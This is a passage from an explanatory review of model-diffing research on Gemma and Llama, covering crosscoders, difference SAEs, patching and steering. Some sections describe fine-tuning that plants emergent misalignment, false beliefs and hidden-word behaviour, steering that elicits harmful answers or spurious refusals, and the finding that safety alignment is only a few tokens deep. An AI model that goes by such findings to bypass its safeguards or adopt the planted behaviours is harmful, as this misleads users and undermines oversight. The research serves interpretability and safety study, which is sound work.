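where the sum leaves out the designated shared latents. A latent with two identical decoder vectors contributes nothing to this prediction, however useful it is for reconstruction. The term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger values damaged the reconstructions.

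Crosscoders learn small differences between models more easily from text in which those differences matter. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt with its answer through both models. The tuned model's answers carry traces of the fine-tuning even when the prompts are unrelated to it. These prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The training data normally included the fine-tuning data too, but the main latents still appeared in two tests without it.

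The ten fine-tuned models, and what the researchers had trained into them, were:

| Type of fine-tuning | Models | Planted change |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 2 | wrong advice on baking cakes; a false result of a Kansas abortion vote |
| Word game | 1 | hiding the word "gold" while giving hints |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | a liking for cats, learned from sequences of numbers |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | broadly harmful behavior, learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice |

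For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the most lopsided decoder lengths and tested them by steering and reading the texts that activated them most. They found a relevant latent in all ten cases, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents. They also say that DFCs don't solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning, but they didn't include a DFC in their comparison.

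The method missed no models, which they describe as a false-positive rate of zero. By the usual definition, though, there were false positives, since in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents had a consistent effect, but checking three candidates takes very little work.

The selected latents would not count as exclusive by the usual standard. In one of the runs without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had 52.5% of its total decoder length on one side. Its shorter vector was about 90% as long as the longer one, which puts the latent well inside the shared band. The two vectors tended to point in different directions, though, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.2. The extra term in the loss rewards any difference between the vectors, whether in direction or length. Relative length is useful here only for ranking candidates.

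Because the design is built to find differences, it might also produce false ones. To test this, Kassem and colleagues trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The shares of decoder length stayed between 49.2% and 50.6%, and no latent passed the steering and activation tests. The margin between 50.6% and 52.5% is narrow, though, so the conclusion depends mostly on the steering tests. A fixed partition needs the same kind of control.

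Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models, which had not been narrowly fine-tuned. Asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly disagreed, but it endorsed the false claim when the baking latent's vector was added. Steering with the main latent for emergent misalignment produced harmful answers in models that did not normally give them. The effect was less specific for subliminal learning, where steering made the original model talk about animals in general rather than cats.

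The team interprets the misalignment result as evidence of a capability that the original model already had but did not normally use, which would mean that fine-tuning activated an existing direction instead of creating a new one. Steering alone can't settle this, because adding a vector may force a model into a state it would never reach on its own. But it does show that the original model's later layers could already turn that direction into the behavior.

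## What the chat-specific latents respond to

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 chat-only latents, and latent scaling found a strong trace in the base model for only one of them. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134. Most of these respond to some aspect of the user's message, such as whether it asks for something harmful or how long an answer it calls for:

| Group | Latent | Responds to |
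|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70149 | requests for harmful instructions |
| | 20384 | stereotypes |
| | 7736 | sensitive content in general |
| | 24613 | harmful content from the user |
| | 38009 | a refusal that the model has just given |
| Type of answer | 10925 | requests for a summary |
| | 54087 | requests to rewrite or paraphrase |
| | 4622 | requests for detail |
| | 69447 | the length of answer requested |
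| | 58070 | requests that lack necessary information |
| Truth and knowledge | 14350 | false statements by the user |
| | 62019 | the same, but mostly on template tokens |
| | 6583 | questions the model lacks the information to answer |
| The assistant and tone | 2138 | questions about the model's own experiences and feelings |
| | 50586 | jokes |

Minder and colleagues consider the 134 latents highly interpretable as a group. But they chose these 15 as interesting examples, so the list doesn't show how common each kind is. All the latents come from one layer of one small model.

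### From activating texts to a label

To label a latent, Minder and colleagues read texts that activate it, sampled from five bands of activation strength ranging from barely active to close to the latent's maximum. Weak activations are useful because a latent can look more specific than it is if one reads only its strongest examples. For example, a latent that seems to detect bomb-making instructions might also respond weakly to chemistry in general.

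They then guessed what the texts had in common and wrote new prompts to confirm or refine the guess. Many of the published prompts come in contrasting sets, where one prompt should activate the latent and a similar one should not. Most of these prompts end with the template tokens that open the model's turn, so the latent is active before the model starts its reply.

For each prompt, the paper gives the latent's highest activation on any token. These numbers can be compared across prompts for the same latent, but not across latents, because the effect of an activation also depends on the length of the latent's decoder vector.

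The same researchers wrote the labels and the test prompts, and they published only a few prompts per latent. So a label can fit every published example and still be too broad or slightly inaccurate.

### Several kinds of refusal

Latent 70149 reaches an activation of 75.8 on the question "How to build a bomb?" but stays at zero on three other prompts that might also make a chat model cautious, "Why are men so evil?", "Should sex hurt?" and "I really don't like french people." Latent 20384 reaches 47.9 on the remark about French people and stays at zero on the bomb question. Latent 7736 is less selective and reaches 64.9, 55.5 and 43.6 on three sensitive prompts.

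The refusal latents do not all respond to the same prompts, which suggests that the chat model represents more than a general need for caution. Latent 7736 comes close to a general caution signal, but 70149 and 20384 distinguish dangerous requests from prejudiced remarks. Steering with these two latents also produces refusals that give different reasons, so they differ in their effects as well as in what activates them. They could still feed into a single refusal mechanism in later layers, which a crosscoder trained on layer 13 would not detect.

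The exact labels are less certain than the contrasts. Latents 20384 and 24613 have different labels in the paper's summary table than in its illustrations. The stereotype label fits the activations of 20384 better, which leaves "harmful content from the user" for 24613. But the two labels overlap, since a hostile remark about French people fits both.

Latent 38009 responds to the model's own refusal rather than to the user's request. It is active after the model has refused, so it can't trigger the refusal. It might help keep the rest of the reply consistent with the refusal, or it might just record that the model refused.

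Refusal takes up a third of the list, which is unsurprising because the Gemma team deliberately kept examples of refusing and hedging in the chat-tuning data. These latents therefore probably reflect an intended change, but a crosscoder alone can't establish that. Anthropic makes the same point about its comparison of unrelated chat models, where features found in only one model could result from a developer's deliberate choice or from something unplanned in the data.

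### What kind of answer the user asked for

Two of the latents for types of answer have particularly clear tests:

| Latent | Prompt | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 10925 | Summarize the following text | 100.6 |
| | Critique the following text | 16.7 |
| 4622 | Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake | 82.2 |
| | Give me a lengthy recipe of an apple cake | 80.6 |
| | Give me a super short recipe of an apple cake | 19.9 |
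| | Give me a one sentence recipe of an apple cake | 0 |

Both prompts for latent 10925 contain the same paragraph from a draft of the researchers' own paper, and only the first word of the instruction differs. Neither the topic nor the presence of a long text can therefore explain why the activation is six times as high for the summary request. The latent is still somewhat active on the critique request, perhaps because the user is again asking the model to work on a text they have provided.

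On the cake prompts, latent 4622 becomes less active as the requested recipe gets shorter, and it is inactive when the user wants a single sentence. Minder and colleagues describe it as a latent for detailed information, but requests for a "detailed" recipe and a "lengthy" one produce almost the same activation, so it might equally represent a long answer. A request for a short recipe with exact quantities would help to distinguish these interpretations.

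Latent 69447 also responds to the requested length, but it is most active when the user asks for a paragraph. So the chat model doesn't seem to represent length with a single latent whose activation increases with the number of words. The crosscoder may have divided the range of lengths between several latents. This division could partly be an artifact of the crosscoder, because a larger or smaller dictionary might split the range differently.

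Latent 4622 barely qualifies as chat-only. Its relative norm difference is 0.907, just above the 0.9 cut-off, so its base vector is nearly a fifth as long as its chat vector. It ranks 93rd among the 134 chat-only latents by this measure, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.08 is the tenth lowest, which places it among the most chat-specific latents by that test. A catalog drawn only from the chat-only group leaves out any similar latents just below the cut-off.

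The remaining two latents in this group respond to requests for rewriting and to requests that lack something the model needs, such as a translation request that doesn't include the text. A related latent in the L1 crosscoder, 72073, is active when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request. It reaches 55.1 on one prompt that calls for clarification but is only weakly active when the user points out a mistake. Another L1 latent, 51823, is more active on broad, conceptual questions than on narrow ones, and the two kinds probably call for different kinds of answer.

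The joke latent, 50586, may belong with these as well. It is active after a joke, and about 68% of its activations are on template tokens, so it plausibly represents a joke that now needs a reply rather than humor itself. The base model probably already has a concept of humor, since jokes are common on the web. The latent's reconstruction ratio of 0.28 is low enough to count as chat-specific, although the base model's reconstruction contains some trace of it.

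### False statements and unanswerable questions

Two latents, 14350 and 62019, are active when the user states something false, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. They are similar, except that 62019 is active mostly on template tokens. This may be because the chat model detects the error while processing the statement and then carries this information forward to where its reply begins. Minder and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the crosscoder could also have split one concept into two latents because the concept's activations look different on template tokens.

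A latent that responds to false statements in general has to use the model's knowledge of the world, because no particular word marks the claim about the Eiffel Tower as false. But the latent might instead be responding to unusual combinations of words, since "Eiffel Tower" and "Texas" rarely occur together. True but surprising statements would be a good control, because a latent for unusual combinations should respond to those too.

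Latent 6583 responds to questions that the model lacks the information to answer:

| Prompt | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| What is the current Gold price? | 52.4 |
| What determines the current Gold price? | 0 |
| How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday? | 46.4 |
| Who are the Giants? | 0 |

The first pair is more informative because both questions contain "current Gold price", so the latent can't be responding only to those words. The latent separates a question that requires today's price from one that a model can answer from general knowledge. In the second pair, the words "MLB" and "yesterday" appear in only one of the questions, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

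The latent activates on two prompts, both of which ask for up-to-date information, and stays inactive on the two general questions. These results support a label such as "needs up-to-date information" better than the broader "knowledge boundaries" that Minder and colleagues use. The broader label has more support in the L1 crosscoder, where latent 57717 has the same description. Its examples include questions about invented things, questions about recent information, and requests that exceed the model's capabilities.

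Latents 6583 and 57717 also have nearly equal reconstruction ratios, 0.25 and 0.24. The two crosscoders were trained on activations from the same two models, so they are not fully independent evidence. But they used different sparsity rules, and an artifact of one rule would be unlikely to appear in such a similar form under the other. The Gemma team's training on examples of hedging might also produce a latent for missing information.

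### Questions about the assistant itself

Latent 2138 responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences. It reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it is most active when the question is about Gemma itself. The two questions differ in tense as well as subject, so "When were people scared?" would have been a closer match. The latent isn't limited to questions about the model, since it still activates on the question about people. It may respond both to emotions or experiences in general and to questions addressed to the assistant.

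The L1 crosscoder has a similar latent, 68066, which is highly active on questions about Gemma itself and on requests for personal opinions. Its activation reaches 47.7 when the user asks for an example of the philosophical issues "you like to think about". This latent's low rank by relative norm difference showed why decoder length is a poor guide to chat-specificity under the L1 penalty.

Another L1 latent, 51408, responds to sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. Its activation reaches 29.2 on "What do you think about war?", but it is inactive on "What do you think about flowers?". Both questions ask for the model's opinion, so that request alone doesn't activate the latent.

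Latent 51408 fails the test for being chat-specific. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, which means that other latents represent much of the same information in the base model. Yet it looks like a typical product of chat-tuning, and its relative norm difference of 0.964 is the highest among the five L1 latents that Minder and colleagues describe in detail. A convincing description of what a latent responds to therefore doesn't guarantee that the base model lacks it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the latent's ratios are not particularly low and say they included it because they found it interesting earlier in their analysis.

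An experiment by Dumas and colleagues suggests that these latents don't contain the model's full identity. They replaced more and more layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the corresponding layers of the chat model. With half of the layers replaced, the combined model began to follow instructions. But when asked "Who trained you?", early versions answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25.

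Dumas and colleagues presume that the chat model's layers represent being a chatbot, and that the base model's remaining layers turn this into "ChatGPT" because that is the most frequently mentioned chatbot in the base model's training text. If so, a layer 13 latent such as 2138 may represent a question to a chatbot about itself, with later layers adding that the chatbot is Gemma. A crosscoder trained on the middle layer would then miss that part of what chat-tuning added. Combining layers from two models can produce behavior that neither model has, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of where the information is.

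### Assistants that only the base model represents

There is much less evidence from larger models. Lindsey and colleagues picked out a few latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by hand, and some of the most interesting ones were specific to the base model. These respond to kinds of human-assistant exchanges that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One is active on conversations between people and a smartphone assistant.

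Kissane and colleagues found something similar in their replication on Gemma 2 2B. They think the base-only latent 12698 is active when an assistant starts to respond to an instruction. The chat-only latent 2325 is active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response begins. They suggest that chat-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of conversations with new ones. The shared latents they looked at were easier to interpret but less interesting. One is active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and makes both models more likely to close the parenthesis.

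Latent 2325 is active where Gemma's chat template would mark the end of the user's turn, although Kissane and colleagues left the template out. The chat model may therefore treat the handover from user to assistant as important even without the template's special tokens.

If chat-tuning replaces old representations, a diff should include what the model lost as well as what it gained. But these base-only latents come from L1 crosscoders, so latent decoupling may have produced some of them. Both models may have the same concept of an assistant's reply but use it in different conversations, which would fit the chatbot latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found among both the base-only and the chat-only latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma has only five base-only latents, which Minder and colleagues say they left relatively unexplored.

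A reader of the replication post offered another explanation, that chat-tuning might make a concept active on every token instead of removing it. The crosscoder could then store the concept in the chat model's constant vector, which adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. Only the base model would still need a latent for the concept, so that latent would look base-only even though the chat model uses the concept too. Half of the crosscoder's training text was general text rather than chat, so the concept would have to be active there as well. This seems possible for something as broad as "I am an assistant", but less likely for conversations with a smartphone.

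### Automated scoring

Reading texts and inventing prompts takes too long to do for thousands of latents. Minder and colleagues therefore also used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to describe latents and a detection test to score the descriptions. The procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the texts that activate a latent into three groups by the strength of the activation, and give Llama ten examples from each group.
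2. Have Llama write a description of what the latent responds to.
3. Collect ten new activating texts from each group, together with texts that do not activate the latent.
4. Use the description to predict which of these texts activate the latent, and score how well the predictions match.

Minder and colleagues chose non-activating texts with a similar meaning to the activating ones. To find them, they used a small language model to convert texts into vectors that represent their meaning, then looked for close matches. A good description therefore has to distinguish a request for help with a crime from, say, a question about criminal law. With random texts, a vague description such as "conversations about crime" would be enough to separate requests for harmful instructions from recipes and sports reports.

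The researchers scored all 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest relative norm differences. They then combined each latent's ranks on the error ratio and reconstruction ratio to order each list, starting with the latents that showed the least trace in the base model.

In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by complete shrinkage and latent decoupling had significantly lower interpretability scores than the least affected ones, which scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were roughly equal throughout the list of chat-specific latents. The L1 penalty therefore seems to have produced many poorly interpretable latents alongside a smaller set of good ones. This agrees with a manual inspection by Dumas and colleagues, in which most L1 latents looked like noise.

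How often the latents are active may explain part of the difference. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher error ratios tend to be active on more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical orderings). A latent that is active in many unrelated contexts is hard to describe in a way that predicts its activations. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder, although its chat-only latents also tend to be active more often than its shared ones.

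The BatchTopK scores are only indirect evidence about the 134 chat-only latents, which make up about 4% of the list. The other 3,042 have a relative norm difference below 0.9, and many of them fail the test for being chat-specific. The scores barely vary along the list, so the 134 are probably about as interpretable as the rest, and being easy to describe is not a sign that a latent is specific to the chat model.

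The detection test also measures only how well a description predicts when a latent is active, so a description could get a perfect score even if the latent has no effect on what the chat model writes.

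## How much of the chat model's behavior the latents account for

Minder and colleagues measured the effect of the latents by building a hybrid of the two models. They run the base model on a conversation up to the middle layer, add selected latents to its activations, and run the chat model's remaining layers on the result. The closer the hybrid's predictions are to the chat model's, the more of the difference between the two models those latents account for.

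### Patching latents into the base model's activations

The experiment has five steps:

1. Run the same conversation through both models and record each model's activations at layer 13.
2. Use the crosscoder's encoder to compute how active each latent is on each token.
3. Take the base model's activation and add what a chosen set of latents contributes to the chat model's reconstruction.
4. Put the result in place of the chat model's own activation, which researchers call patching, and run the rest of the chat model.
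5. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

The patched activation in step 4 is

h = xᵇ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᶜ

where the sum covers only the chosen latents.

The comparison in step 5 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(t) is the hybrid's probability for token t and q(t) is the chat model's, then

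KL = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

This is zero if the two agree on every token, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, "Sure" and "I", and that the chat model gives "Sure" a probability of 80%:

| Activation at the handover | "Sure" | "I" | KL | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base activation | 50% | 50% | 0.223 | 0% |
| Base activation plus latents | 70% | 30% | 0.028 | 87% |
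| Chat activation | 80% | 20% | 0 | 100% |

The latents close 87% of the gap in KL but move the probability only two thirds of the way to the chat model's. KL falls steeply at first and then levels off as the probabilities get closer, so closing most of the KL gap can still leave a noticeable difference in the probabilities.

Every version of the hybrid includes the chat model's later layers, so the experiment measures only what chat-tuning changed in the first half of the model. Turning a base model into a chat model this way also still requires running the chat model, because the encoder needs the chat model's activations to compute the latents.

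Minder and colleagues compare the selected latents with three baselines:

| Baseline | Patched activation | Added to the base activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | xᵇ | nothing |
| All | x̂ᶜ + (xᵇ − x̂ᵇ) | the difference between the two reconstructions |
| Error | x̂ᵇ + (xᶜ − x̂ᶜ) | the difference between the two reconstruction errors |

The additions for All and Error sum to xᶜ − xᵇ, the full difference between the models. All contains the part that the crosscoder captured, and Error contains the part it missed.

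The All condition replaces each latent's base contribution with its chat contribution, while the formula for selected latents adds the chat contribution without removing the base one. The two agree if a latent's base vector has zero length. But if the base vector points the same way as the chat vector and is half as long, half of what the formula adds is already in the base activation.

### What the crosscoder captures and what it misses

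The main test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and responses from the Gemma chat model. Minder and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over full responses and, separately, over the second through tenth tokens.

Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 penalty seems to affect how a crosscoder divides the difference among its latents rather than how much of the difference it captures.

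The reconstruction error did slightly better than the latents over full responses, but more than twice as badly on the early tokens. The crosscoders thus capture much of what shapes the opening of a response, but they miss at least as much relevant information as they capture over the whole response. In their account of these experiments, Dumas and colleagues put both the reconstruction and the error at about 60%.

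These percentages can add up to more than 100 because KL falls more slowly as the probabilities get closer to the chat model's. If the reconstruction and the error each moved the probabilities halfway there, each alone would leave about a quarter of the original KL and so close about 75% of the gap.

The BatchTopK crosscoder explains 87% to 88% of the variance in each model's activations, but most of that variance is common to both models. The difference between the models is much smaller, so an error of 12% or 13% can contain a large part of it.

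Some of the error could come from known latents with slightly wrong strengths or directions, rather than from undiscovered chat concepts. A sparse dictionary can capture at least some of it, since an SAE trained directly on the activation differences closed 88% of the gap.

The latents most specific to the chat model account for only a small part of what the crosscoder captures. When Dumas and colleagues patched in only the latents whose latent scaling ratio fell below a cutoff (0.3 or 0.6), they closed about 10% to 20% of the gap between the base and chat models. Patching in all the latents closed 60%. Much of the rest of that 60% probably comes from latents that both models use but whose decoder vectors differ in length or direction. A catalog of chat-specific latents would omit these shared latents, even though together they may matter more for the chat model's output.

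### Testing the two rankings

The patching experiment also tests the relative norm difference without relying on how well a latent fits the base model's activations. If a high score marks what chat-tuning added, latents with high scores should close more of the gap than latents with low scores.

Minder and colleagues reused the two lists of 3,176 latents from the interpretability test, one from each crosscoder. They split each in half by relative norm difference and patched in one half at a time. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did about as well as the lower half, or worse.

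Ranking the same latents by latent scaling did separate the important L1 latents from the rest, and on the early tokens the better half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. So the L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat latents, but their decoder lengths didn't distinguish them from the false ones.

Repeating the experiment with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M gave similar results. That dataset is much larger, so the estimates are more precise, but other models wrote its responses and the crosscoder had been trained on it.

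The upper half of the list has 1,588 latents, so the 50% figure doesn't show how much the 134 BatchTopK latents labeled chat-only contribute on their own.

### Template tokens

Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents have most of their activations on template tokens. The share of activations on these tokens varies widely among the latents they describe:

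| Latent | Responds to | Activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 38009 | a refusal that the model has just given | 97% |
| 4622 | requests for detail | 93% |
| 54087 | requests to rewrite or paraphrase | 59% |
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | 27% |
| 14350 | false statements by the user | 16% |

The L1 crosscoder shows the same tendency. Of the five latents described in detail, the four that pass the test for being chat-specific have 72% to 93% of their activations on template tokens. Latent 51408, which responds to sensitive topics and fails the test, has only 20%.

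To measure how much the template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's true activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This left a KL of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens, as good as or slightly better than patching in the most chat-specific half of the latents. They excluded the first response token from all the early averages because its prediction comes directly from the last template token, so its KL would automatically have been almost zero.

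We can estimate the original gap from these numbers. If patching the template tokens closed about half of the early gap, the early KL without patching must have been about 1. The early KL was more than three times the KL over full responses, so the KL over full responses was at most about a third. By this rough estimate, patching the template tokens closes about half of the early gap but no more than about 30% of the gap over full responses.

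Template tokens could matter partly because they are unfamiliar to the base model. Its activations on these tokens may be unusual enough to disrupt the chat model's later layers. Replacing those activations with the chat model's would then improve the predictions even if the chat model stored nothing of interest there. For the same reason, a latent active mostly on template tokens could easily get a low latent scaling ratio, even if the base model represents the same concept on other tokens.

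Research on refusals gives more direct evidence that chat models use the template tokens. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six chat models, including the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and examined the models' attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. On harmful requests, many heads shifted their attention from the request to the template tokens that follow it. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one head shifted from the word "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

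Attention alone doesn't show that the information affects the decision. To test whether it does, Leong and colleagues took a model processing a harmful request and replaced the information its heads read from either the request or the template with information from a harmless request. They then used a simple classifier on the model's final activation to estimate whether it was about to comply. Replacing the template information in a few heads had a large effect, while replacing the request information had much less effect in most of the models.

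The template is identical for every request, so any information about harm must come from the user's words. These results suggest that the models gather this information on the template tokens and use it from there when they begin to answer. Some chat-specific latents could represent part of this information, although Leong and colleagues studied only refusal and didn't use a crosscoder.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) extends the finding to more models, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss. A linear classifier could easily separate harmful from harmless content at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. When the researchers reinserted those tokens partway through a response, the signal became clearer the more the model had already written.

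### Why the models differ most at the start of a response

The high KL on early tokens matches an older result about safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer. The two versions of each model differed much more on the first few tokens of the answer than on later ones.

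Qi and colleagues argue that training can make a model refuse by changing little more than the first words of its answers. The Gemma 7B base model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of the requests, but this fell to 1.0% when they began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so chat-tuning mainly had to make it start one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this pattern to training. Once a response has begun, the text so far largely determines what comes next, so training on later tokens produces only small updates. Training therefore mostly affects the tokens that start the refusal.

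Minder and colleagues also found that the models differ most early in the response in ordinary conversations, where most requests presumably don't call for a refusal. A likely reason is that the opening sets the language, tone and type of answer, and even a base model can then continue in the same style. The crosscoder does best where the models differ most, so its 78% on early tokens is more useful than an average over the whole response would suggest.

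Newer kinds of safety training can make a model differ from its base throughout a response, not just at the start. With the reasoning-based method in *SAVeR²* (2026), the KL between the trained model and its base stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts but low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and its predictions also differ from the base model's throughout. If crosscoders generally capture the start of a response better than the rest, they might miss more of what such training changes.

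### Steering with two refusal latents

Patching measures the combined effect of many latents, while steering can show what a single latent does. Minder and colleagues steered the Gemma chat model with two of the refusal latents, 70149 (harmful instructions) and 20384 (stereotypes). They asked a harmless question, "How do I make cheese?", and added the following to the layer 13 activation on every token of the prompt:

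α × (the latent's highest observed activation) × dᶜ

The strength α was 1 for latent 70149 and 5 for latent 20384, which needed stronger steering. The steering didn't apply to the tokens of the response.

With latent 70149, the model wrote that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home because the process is complex and requires safety precautions. With latent 20384, it warned that stereotypes about the topic are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. In both cases, it then explained how cheese is made.

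Each reason for refusing fits the prompts that normally activate the corresponding latent, which supports the labels. Neither reason makes much sense for a question about cheese, so the model is unlikely to have taken them from the question.

The experiment doesn't show that the model relies on these latents when it refuses a real harmful request. To test that, one could remove latent 70149's contribution while the model reads "How to build a bomb?" and see whether it still refuses. Steering also pushes the model outside its normal range, particularly with latent 20384, where the added vector corresponds to five times the highest activation observed. The researchers steered only the chat model here, so the result can't show whether the base model would react to the same directions.

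A further check is to steer with latents that should have no effect. Kassem and colleagues did this in narrowly fine-tuned models and found that latents outside the group with the most lopsided decoder lengths consistently failed to change the behavior, so adding an arbitrary latent's vector was not enough. For the cheese question, a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, because steering strongly enough in any of many directions might make a cautious chat model refuse.

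Minder and colleagues suggest that the model eventually answers because it can correct itself despite the steered input. This may be partly because the steering affects only the prompt. As the response grows, the model can draw on more unsteered tokens, and the question is still a request for a recipe. Here the model gave a harmless answer despite an opening refusal, whereas in the tests by Qi and colleagues such a refusal was usually enough to prevent a harmful answer.

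## Finding what chat-tuning added without a crosscoder

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations in full, so it uses most of its latents to represent what the models share. In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues, who had also worked on the crosscoder paper, questioned whether the crosscoder should be the default dictionary for model diffing. They trained simpler dictionaries on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. One of these, trained only on the differences between the two models' activations, captured more of what makes the chat model behave differently than the crosscoder did.

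The main alternatives are:

| Method | Learns to reconstruct | How researchers pick candidates | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat SAE | chat activations | low latent scaling ratio ν | old concepts used in new contexts |
| Difference SAE | chat minus base activations | low ν, or effect on the output | how a change relates to what the models share |
| Base SAE | base activations | latents more active in the tuned model | concepts the base model lacks |
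| Stage-wise diffing | base activations, then the tuned model's | latents that change during retraining | old concepts used in new contexts |
| Activation Difference Lens | nothing | none, since it has no latents | changes that depend on the context |

### A dictionary of the chat model alone

Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE (the "chat SAE") on the chat model's activations at layer 13, then used latent scaling to find the latents that are barely present in the base model. An SAE has only one decoder, so decoder lengths can't be compared between the models, and "chat-specific" here means only a low ν.

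This produced many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The new latents were also active about as often as shared ones, whereas the crosscoder's chat-specific latents were active unusually often. Dumas and colleagues describe the new latents as highly interpretable, but support this with examples rather than scores.

A chat SAE is poorly suited to finding old concepts that the chat model uses in new contexts. Suppose a latent for declining requests is active on 100 tokens. On 80 of them, in rejection letters, both models represent the concept equally strongly. On the other 20, in conversations with a chatbot, only the chat model represents it. The latent's ν is then 0.8, so the latent looks shared. A crosscoder could use a separate latent for those 20 tokens, with a ν near zero. Training also doesn't particularly encourage the chat SAE to represent concepts that chat-tuning removed,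 and the SAE must learn to represent the whole chat model before anyone can look for differences.

### A dictionary of the differences

The difference SAE avoids most of that work. Its input on each token is xᶜ − xᵇ, the chat model's activation minus the base model's, and it learns to reconstruct this difference from a few latents. A concept that both models represent equally strongly cancels out before training begins.

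A latent's decoder vector now describes a change, but latent scaling can still relate it to the two models. For a single concept that doesn't overlap with any other, the possible cases look like this:

| Effect of chat-tuning | Base strength | Chat strength | Difference | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the concept | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Strengthens it | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | no latent |
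| Weakens it | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 2.5 |

If chat-tuning weakens a concept, the latent's decoder vector points away from that concept, and ν rises above 1. Selecting latents with a low ν therefore leaves out concepts that chat-tuning weakened, even if they matter for the model's behavior.

The subtraction can also leave differences of little interest. Gemma's chat activations are generally larger than the base model's. If they were all 5% larger and researchers didn't rescale them first, the difference would contain every concept in the text at 5% of its original strength.

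Dumas and colleagues also ran the patching experiment with these dictionaries. The table shows how much of the KL gap each one closed:

| Added to the base activation | Crosscoder | Chat SAE | Difference SAE | Difference SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with ν below 0.3 | 10–20% | 10–20% | over 40% | 37% |
| Latents with ν below 0.6 | 10–20% | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Full reconstruction of the difference | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
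| What the reconstruction misses | 60% | – | 30% | – |

The last column controls for the number of chat-specific latents. The larger difference SAE had far more of them than the crosscoder, which could have explained its lead. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained a smaller one with only as many latents as the activations have dimensions, which is 1/32 of the crosscoder's total. It did almost as well as the larger one.

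Even with this control, a difference SAE has more latents active on a token that describe how the models differ. Both kinds of dictionary have about 100 active latents per token, but all of the difference SAE's describe the difference between the models, while most of the crosscoder's describe the text that both models are reading.

The experiment also suits the difference SAE better than the crosscoder. The hybrid model matches the chat model exactly when xᶜ − xᵇ is added to the base activation, and a difference SAE learns to produce this vector. A crosscoder's estimate is the difference between two reconstructions, so it contains the errors of both. The result still shows how much of the behavioral change a sparse dictionary can capture. But a high score doesn't show that the latents are meaningful, because the raw difference would close 100% of the gap without explaining anything.

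The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance in its input and the chat SAE 91%, yet the difference SAE did better in the patching experiment. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that part of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behavior. I would put less weight on this observation, because the two percentages are of different quantities. If the difference had a tenth of the variance of the chat activations, missing 18% of it would be a much smaller error than missing 9% of the chat activations.

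### Choosing latents by their effect on the next token

Dumas and colleagues point to concurrent work by Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), who also trained a difference SAE on Gemma 2 2B but chose latents by their effect on the output instead of by ν. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find a token in a conversation where the base and chat models' predictions have a high KL divergence.
2. For each latent, calculate how fast the KL would fall if one added a small amount of its decoder vector to the base model's activation.
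3. Select the latent that would reduce it fastest.

The second step is a form of attribution, which estimates each latent's influence from a derivative, so researchers don't have to rerun the model for every latent.

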